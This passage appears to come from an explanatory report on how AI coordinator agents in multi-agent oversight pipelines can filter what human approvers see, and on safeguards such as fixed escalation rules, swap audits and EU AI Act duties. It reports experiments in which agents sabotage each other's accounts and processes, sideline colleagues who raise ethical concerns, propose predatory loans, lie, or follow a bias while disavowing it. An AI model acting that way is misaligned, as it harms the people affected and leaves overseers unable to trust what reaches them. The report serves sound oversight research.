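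This again takes more time and effort. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested six ways of slowing down or redirecting 24 people's use of a chatbot, including ways to get them to contribute more. All six increased the workload, the time the task took and people's sense that the result was their own. That sense of ownership is not evidence of independent judgement, since most of the analysts in the trial also felt the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's.

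Presenting the best argument for both options addresses the one-sidedness more directly. But a coordinator that favours one option could still write a better case for it. A program could instead have a fresh copy of the model write each case, then show the human both cases in random order, since order can sway human judges. Turner suggests a simpler version, in which an analyst gives a coding agent standing instructions to state its choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently.

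Nobody can give every choice this much attention. The paper on the trial recommends that organisations decide which decisions need a person's own judgement and set aside time for them. Otherwise, a signature on a recommendation is weak evidence that anyone used their own judgement. An analyst can look for these decisions by repeating the analysis with different choices. Four choices with two options each give 16 combinations, which a coding agent could often run in little extra time. If the recommendation stays the same whichever way the farms are weighted, the analyst can leave the weighting to the agent. If it changes, the analyst should choose the weighting before hearing which one the agent prefers.

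## Coordinators in oversight pipelines and ways to limit their influence

Some companies now have AI agents check other AI agents' work before a person approves it. An oversight pipeline is this chain of agents and people that an AI system's work passes through before it takes effect. The approver is the person or agent who must accept or reject what the coordinator submits.

In the release example, suppose worker agents wrote the new version, which lets the company's customer-service agent pay refunds without asking a human. A serious fault makes the program pay twice if two requests for the same refund arrive at the same moment. The coordinator assigns the work, briefs the five reviewers and merges their reviews. A release manager makes the final decision.

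| Step | What the coordinator chooses | What the release manager can no longer see |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning the work | One worker writes the refund code and another the account records, and neither has to test them together | That nobody had the job of preventing double payments |
| Briefing the reviewers | All five check the code against a specification that doesn't mention simultaneous requests | Faults that reviewers might have found without this instruction |
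| Merging the reviews | The security reviewer's warning about simultaneous requests and a complaint about missing log entries become one "record-keeping issue" | That one reviewer feared a loss of money |
| Escalating | This release goes to the manager because it is large, while smaller ones with similar issues go straight through | The smaller releases |
| Submitting the decision | The manager can approve the release or delay it by a week | The option of releasing with automatic refunds switched off |

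A coordinator could make all of these choices in good faith to save time, and everything the manager reads could be true. Neely (2026), in *The agent can prepare the decision without owning it (Arca)*, discusses a similar arrangement at a wealth management firm. According to the company, its agents prepare financial plans but cannot move money or write to clients, and a human adviser reviews each plan and carries it out. Neely admires those limits but points out that an adviser who receives selected evidence and ranked options is "deciding inside a frame the agent built".

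Escalation is particularly hard for an approver to check. Suppose the workers produce 1,000 changes a week, 40 of them with a serious fault, and the coordinator sends the manager 50 changes, including 20 of the faulty ones. A manager who catches all 20 has a perfect record, but the other 20 still reach users. The manager can't read everything either, because 1,000 changes at ten minutes each would take 167 hours. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) includes "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures it examines. Someone or something has to filter the changes, and in many pipelines the coordinator does it.

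### Why extra reviewers may add little

A company might respond by adding reviewers, but how much this helps depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose a briefing directs reviewers to the faulty part of the code 80% of the time, and a reviewer who looks there finds the fault half the time. The table compares reviewers who share one briefing with reviewers who each receive a separate briefing of the same quality.

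| Reviewers | Chance that someone finds the fault, shared briefing | Chance that someone finds the fault, separate briefings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 77.5% | 92.2% |
| 10 | 79.9% | 99.4% |

With a shared briefing, no number of reviewers can raise the chance of catching a fault above 80%, because the other 20% of the time they are all looking in the wrong place. If they also share a model, and every copy misses the same fifth of faults, the limit falls to 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. When the reviewers miss a fault for either reason, the release manager sees five clean reviews.

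Using different models may help less than hoped. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) questions the idea that models from different companies make different enough errors for a majority vote to be reliable. It found that a panel of nine LLM judges was worth about two independent votes, and that adding judges beyond the fifth made almost no difference. A correlation of about 0.44 between judges would produce this result under the formula for effective group size given earlier. Weighting the judges differently cannot solve the problem, because the missing information isn't in their answers.

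Copies of one model can make the same choice even on trivial matters. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 18 of 30 agents that started work at the same time gave their code branch the same name. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more because they will have different backgrounds and contexts. A coordinator that sends every reviewer the same briefing removes some of that variety.

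Letting the reviewers confer does not reliably solve the problem. Reid and colleagues (2025) describe a "conformity bias" in which agents reinforce one another's errors instead of judging independently, and reach a false consensus.

### Bias at the centre of a network

How far a slanted message spreads also depends on the sender's position. In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) tested this with five copies of a model that judged 1,000 people from each of three datasets. Depending on the dataset, the copies predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, would reoffend, or would return to hospital. In some runs, the researchers replaced chosen agents' answers with biased ones, always yes for men and no for women, each with an openly sexist justification. They then counted how many later decisions differed from those in a matching run without the replacement.

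In the star layout, a central agent sends its decision to four outer agents, reads their replies and makes the final decision. In the fully connected network, each agent sees the answers of all the others, while in the mesh each agent sees the answers of three others. Both networks end with a majority vote. In the chain, each agent sees only the previous agent's answer. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, the model that most clearly adopted the bias.

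| Where the biased answers entered | Later decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| Star, central agent | About 27% of the outer agents' decisions and 22% of the centre's final decisions |
| Star, one to three outer agents | Almost none of the centre's final decisions |
| Star, all four outer agents | About 13.5% of the centre's final decisions |
| Fully connected, four of five agents | Up to 12% of agents' later decisions |
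| Mesh, four of five agents | Up to 10% of agents' later decisions |
| Chain, first agent | About 25% of the second agent's decisions |
| Chain, second agent | About 32% of the third agent's decisions |

In the star network, biasing the central agent changed more decisions than biasing all four outer agents, and the centre was the most influential position for every model tested. But the central agent also made the final decision, which a coordinator without a vote cannot do. The 27% figure is more relevant to such coordinators because it measures how one opening message from the central agent changed the judgments of the agents that received it.

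Elsewhere, majority voting somewhat reduced the effect of bias. In one mesh test with four biased agents, 10% of individual decisions changed but only 5% of group decisions did. In the chain, bias generally had more effect when it entered closer to the end. For Gemma-4-26B, biasing the first agent changed 17% of later decisions, and biasing the second-to-last agent changed 30%. A coordinator that writes the final briefing for a human approver is in a similar position to the second-to-last agent.

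Chataigner and colleagues also tested a cycle, a chain whose last agent reports back to the first for a final decision. About 14% of final decisions changed when the last agent delivered the sexist answer directly, compared with 28% when the bias entered one step earlier and the last agent passed it on in its own words. The researchers suggest that explicit bias may be easier to notice and resist. If so, a coordinator that politely rewrites a prejudiced review could make it more persuasive. Some agents also rejected sexist reasoning in writing while changing their decisions to match the bias, so an approver who read only the justifications would miss the bias's effect.

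The experiments used small groups of identical models on simple tasks, and the briefings were blunter than most real ones. More capable models may be harder to steer, since allowing Qwen3-8B to reason before answering reduced the effect on fairness, especially in the chain and the cycle.

In a different experiment, layout mattered little. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with an ethical one. The teams did better on business and worse on ethics. In one task, a bank wanted more profitable loans. A single Claude Opus 4.1 agent scored 0.1 out of 1 on business and 1.0 on ethics, while a team of the same agents scored 0.8 on business and 0.35 on ethics. The team proposed targeting people in low-income areas with loans that refinanced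 automatically.

Coordination failures help explain the gap. In the software tasks, the teams split up the work and no agent kept track of the ethical goal for the whole system. In the consultancy tasks, some agents ignored emails from colleagues who raised ethical concerns, or left them out of later conversations. The same could happen to the security reviewer in a release pipeline, and the release manager would see, at most, a shorter list of participants. But flat, hierarchical and hub-and-spoke teams did not differ much. The team design feature that mattered was the share of agents with red-teamed prompts, meant to provoke bad behaviour. The choice of model also mattered, with Opus 4.5 showing much smaller gaps. The study therefore supports checking what a whole team does, but it doesn't show that having a coordinator makes a team less ethical.

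### How laboratories use coordinators, and the case for strong ones

The largest recent example comes from Anthropic. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of one lead agent and 999 helpers that proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The lead had instructions to split the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers had instructions to ask the lead if a task was unclear.

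The lead had great authority over the work but much less over what counted as success. Anthropic's staff supplied the 60 statements to prove, and a grader checked the proofs. All the agents could use a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record results, so information didn't have to pass through the lead. Safety checks also bypassed the lead. A classifier examined each command and file edit before it ran, and an offline monitor reviewed every action the team took.

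A proof is unusually safe to delegate because the lead's persuasiveness can't affect whether it passes the checker, whereas a release has no such checker. Even so, a computer can confirm only that a proof matches a statement, not that the statement is the one people wanted. Anthropic reports that in an earlier run, in which Claude agents proved the theorem over 11 days, people wrote only the one-line goal. The agents wrote the intermediate statements and checked one another's.

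Strong coordinators save time, because agents don't have to negotiate over every task, and they can keep a large project coherent. Claude's first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. They overcame this by moving to a platform that recorded which pieces were ready for work. Bringing information together also improves judgment. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, with the decisive facts spread among the agents. Groups built on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups built on other models 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

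A coordinator can also make it clear who is responsible. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three agents each had orders to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew about the others. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts to kill each other's processes. An agent with authority to choose one language could have prevented the conflict, or at least asked a human which order to follow. With one coordinator, people know where to look for the decision that caused a failure.

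But authority by itself does not produce good coordination. When Anthropic asked teams of agents to build a computer game, appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and the games were bad either way. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) advises developers to start with the simplest arrangement that could work. There is a better case for letting a strong coordinator assign and track work than for letting it decide which warnings a human sees, and a company can give an agent the first job without the second.

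### Letting people and agents go round the coordinator

Randomising the order of options and collecting full rankings limit a coordinator's control of the ballot. Other safeguards change who can do what in the pipeline, and most of them require one company to control all the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish this case from one where several companies' agents work under shared rules, and from the open internet, where no company can inspect or replace everyone else's agents.

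The simplest change is to let voters and approvers add options. If the coordinator leaves an option out, someone else who thinks of it can then add it. The release manager could write in "release with automatic refunds switched off", but only after learning that the refunds are the danger. Under plurality voting, a new option can also split the vote. Reviewers need time to assess each addition, and the coordinator could set a deadline that leaves no time to add any. A company could reserve a fixed period for additions after the reviews come in.

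Direct access to the original reports protects the manager against a coordinator that softens or drops a warning, but it doesn't help with warnings that the briefing kept reviewers from writing. Reading five four-page reviews also takes time, and a busy manager will often read only the summary. A quicker option is for each reviewer to write one sentence about the most serious problem it found, which a program copies unchanged to the top of the manager's page. Each reviewer should also be able to contact the manager directly, so that an agent the coordinator has left out can still object.

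Access to every report helps only if the reader can tell which ones to trust. In an Anthropic experiment, an agent chose routes and made similar decisions using overlapping reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody warned the agent, but the lies contradicted what other scouts reported. As the lies became more frequent, accuracy in choosing routes stayed near 85% for Claude Mythos 5 and fell to 62% for the Sonnet models. An approver agent built on a weaker model might have access to every report and still trust the wrong one.

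### Dividing the coordinator's job

A company can have two coordinators prepare the same decision separately and show the approver where they disagree. Suppose each omits a serious warning 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both omit it only 1% of the time. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, both omit it 5.5% of the time. If they always fail together, the second coordinator adds nothing. The coordinators should therefore run on different models, write their own briefings and use separate reviewers where possible.

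Anthropic's search for security flaws in 15 open-source projects suggests that a second approach can find flaws the first one misses. In one version, 45 agents chose where to look, reviewed each other's findings and left the final judgment to a separate arbiter. They found 266 flaws. In the other version, each agent searched an assigned part of the code alone. Together they found 21 flaws, nine of which the first group had missed. The two versions searched partly different code and used different amounts of computing, which explains some of the difference in results.

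Using two coordinators roughly doubles the cost of coordination, and the approver has to settle their disagreements. These may be frequent, since Lee and colleagues found that summaries by different models led to different decisions about a quarter of the time. A program should display both versions side by side, because if a third agent merges them into one briefing, the company has a single coordinator again.

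Another way to divide the job is to have separate agents choose the options, summarise the reviews and close the discussion. This prevents some powerful combinations of roles. For example, an agent that decides when to stop cannot wait for its preferred option to take the lead if it never sees the polls. However, each agent still fully controls its own step, and three copies of one model may share a bias without communicating.

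Splitting the role also loses some of the coherence that made a coordinator useful. The teams Shen and colleagues studied neglected the ethical goal partly because each agent attended only to its own part. Agents that pass their work along in a line also form a chain, the layout in which Chataigner and colleagues found that a late biased message changed the most decisions. It is safer for each agent to work from the original reviews than from the previous agent's version of them.

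### Escalation rules and logs

Fixed escalation rules take away the coordinator's discretion over what reaches a human. One rule might send the manager every change that affects payments, and another every change that any reviewer rates as serious. A program can apply both rules without asking the coordinator, but the second can create a lot of work. If each of the five reviewers wrongly rates 5% of harmless changes as serious, independently of the others, about 23% of harmless changes go to the manager. With nearly 1,000 harmless changes a week, and ten minutes spent on each one escalated, that takes the manager about 37 hours a week.

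Requiring two serious ratings would cut false alarms to about 2%, but a serious rating from the only specialist to notice a fault would no longer be enough. The company could instead keep the single-reviewer rule for payments and security and require two ratings elsewhere. Rules cannot anticipate every danger. A coordinator that classifies the changes might also label one in a way that avoids a rule, so the label should depend on something a program can check, such as which files the change edits.

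Reviewing a random sample covers part of what the rules miss. In the earlier example, the coordinator let through 950 changes, 20 of them with serious faults. If a program chose 50 of these changes at random each week for full human review, the sample would have about a 66% chance of including at least one of the 20, rising to nearly 99% over four weeks. The reviews would add about eight hours of work a week. They would reveal that the coordinator was letting faulty changes through, though they would miss most of those changes.

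Logs of discarded options also help mostly after the event. If a program records every option before the coordinator can edit the list, the approver can look up what was removed and ask for it back. Over time the log can expose a pattern, such as a coordinator discarding 40 cautious options and 10 bold ones when reviewers proposed equal numbers of each. Chance would almost never produce such a split, but the cautious options might have been worse, so somebody would have to read a sample of them. Storing the log is easy, but reading it takes a lot of work. The log also omits options that nobody proposed because of how the coordinator had briefed the reviewers.

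### A swap audit with numbers

The safeguards so far block particular moves by the coordinator. A swap audit measures how much influence remains by changing only the coordinator and comparing the decisions. Suppose the company takes a random sample from its large store of past release decisions, including releases that never reached the manager. It flips a coin to assign each one to a coordinator told to favour release or one told to favour holding, both of which must stay truthful. The reviewers' models, instructions and access to evidence stay the same, and an AI approver makes the final decision.

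The company wants to detect a coordinator effect of 10 percentage points. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two probabilities of release, the standard estimate of how many decisions it needs for each leaning is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size. With probabilities of 55% and 45%, the formula gives 389 decisions for each leaning, or 778 altogether. A sample of about 190 for each leaning would have a margin of error of 10 points, but it would miss a true 10-point effect about half the time. Detecting a 5-point effect would take about 1,560 for each leaning.

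Suppose 222 of 389 releases are approved under the coordinator that favours release, and 167 of 389 under the one that favours holding. The approval rates are 57% and 43%, so the estimated effect is 14 points, give or take about seven. The company now knows that a coordinator's preference can change its decisions. It can add one safeguard, such as copying each reviewer's main warning to the approver, and repeat the audit to see whether the effect shrinks.

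Running every case under both coordinators requires fewer cases. If the two lead to different decisions in 20% of cases, 15% in the expected direction and 5% in the other, about 150 cases are enough to detect the 10-point difference. This doesn't work with human approvers, because they would remember the case. The company would instead have to assign coordinators at random to new decisions, and at 20 a week it would need 39 weeks to reach 778 decisions. It would also be deliberately slanting real decisions, so it should try this only where both options are acceptable.

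In a second audit, which needs no deliberately biased coordinator, the company runs each case twice with its usual coordinator and once with a replacement built on another model. If the two usual runs disagree in 8% of cases and the replacement disagrees with a usual run in 20%, the swap accounts for about 12 percentage points of the disagreement. Chataigner and colleagues used the same kind of baseline because some of their models changed many decisions from run to run without any biased input. They also found that totals can hide changes in individual decisions. For one Gemma model in the chain, biased answers reversed up to 20% of final decisions, while a measure of fairness between men and women barely moved. Similarly, two coordinators could approve the same number of releases but different ones.

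Each of the 778 decisions in the first audit takes seven agent runs (five reviewers, the coordinator and the approver), or more if the discussion is long, so the audit takes at least 5,446 runs. The result applies only to leanings and cases like those in the audit. A coordinator explicitly instructed to take sides may be more forceful than one with a slight habit of doing so. Neither audit can reveal a slant that both coordinators share. To detect one, the company needs cases with known faults, so that it can count how many each version of the pipeline lets through.

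### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act already addresses part of the problem. It requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). This legal category includes many systems used in hiring, education and credit assessment. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

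The people in charge of oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The law mentions this bias particularly for systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions, which include coordinators that brief approvers.

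Awareness of over-reliance may not be enough to prevent it. The expert analysts in Anthropic's trial could overrule their agent but still followed its randomly assigned preference in 86% of analytical decisions. The legal study *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law concentrates on AI providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. It also argues that the duty to enable awareness will probably be hard to enforce. Article 14 doesn't expressly entitle approvers to the original reports or a list of discarded options, although a regulator might conclude that nobody can properly monitor some systems without them.

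The Act goes further for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, except in policing, migration, border control and asylum where this requirement is disproportionate under the law. The check would be much weaker if both people read the same coordinator's briefing than if each compared the original images.

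These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. The amendment, published on EUR-Lex, moves the start to 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems on the Act's own list of uses. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. Systems in use before the relevant date have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030.
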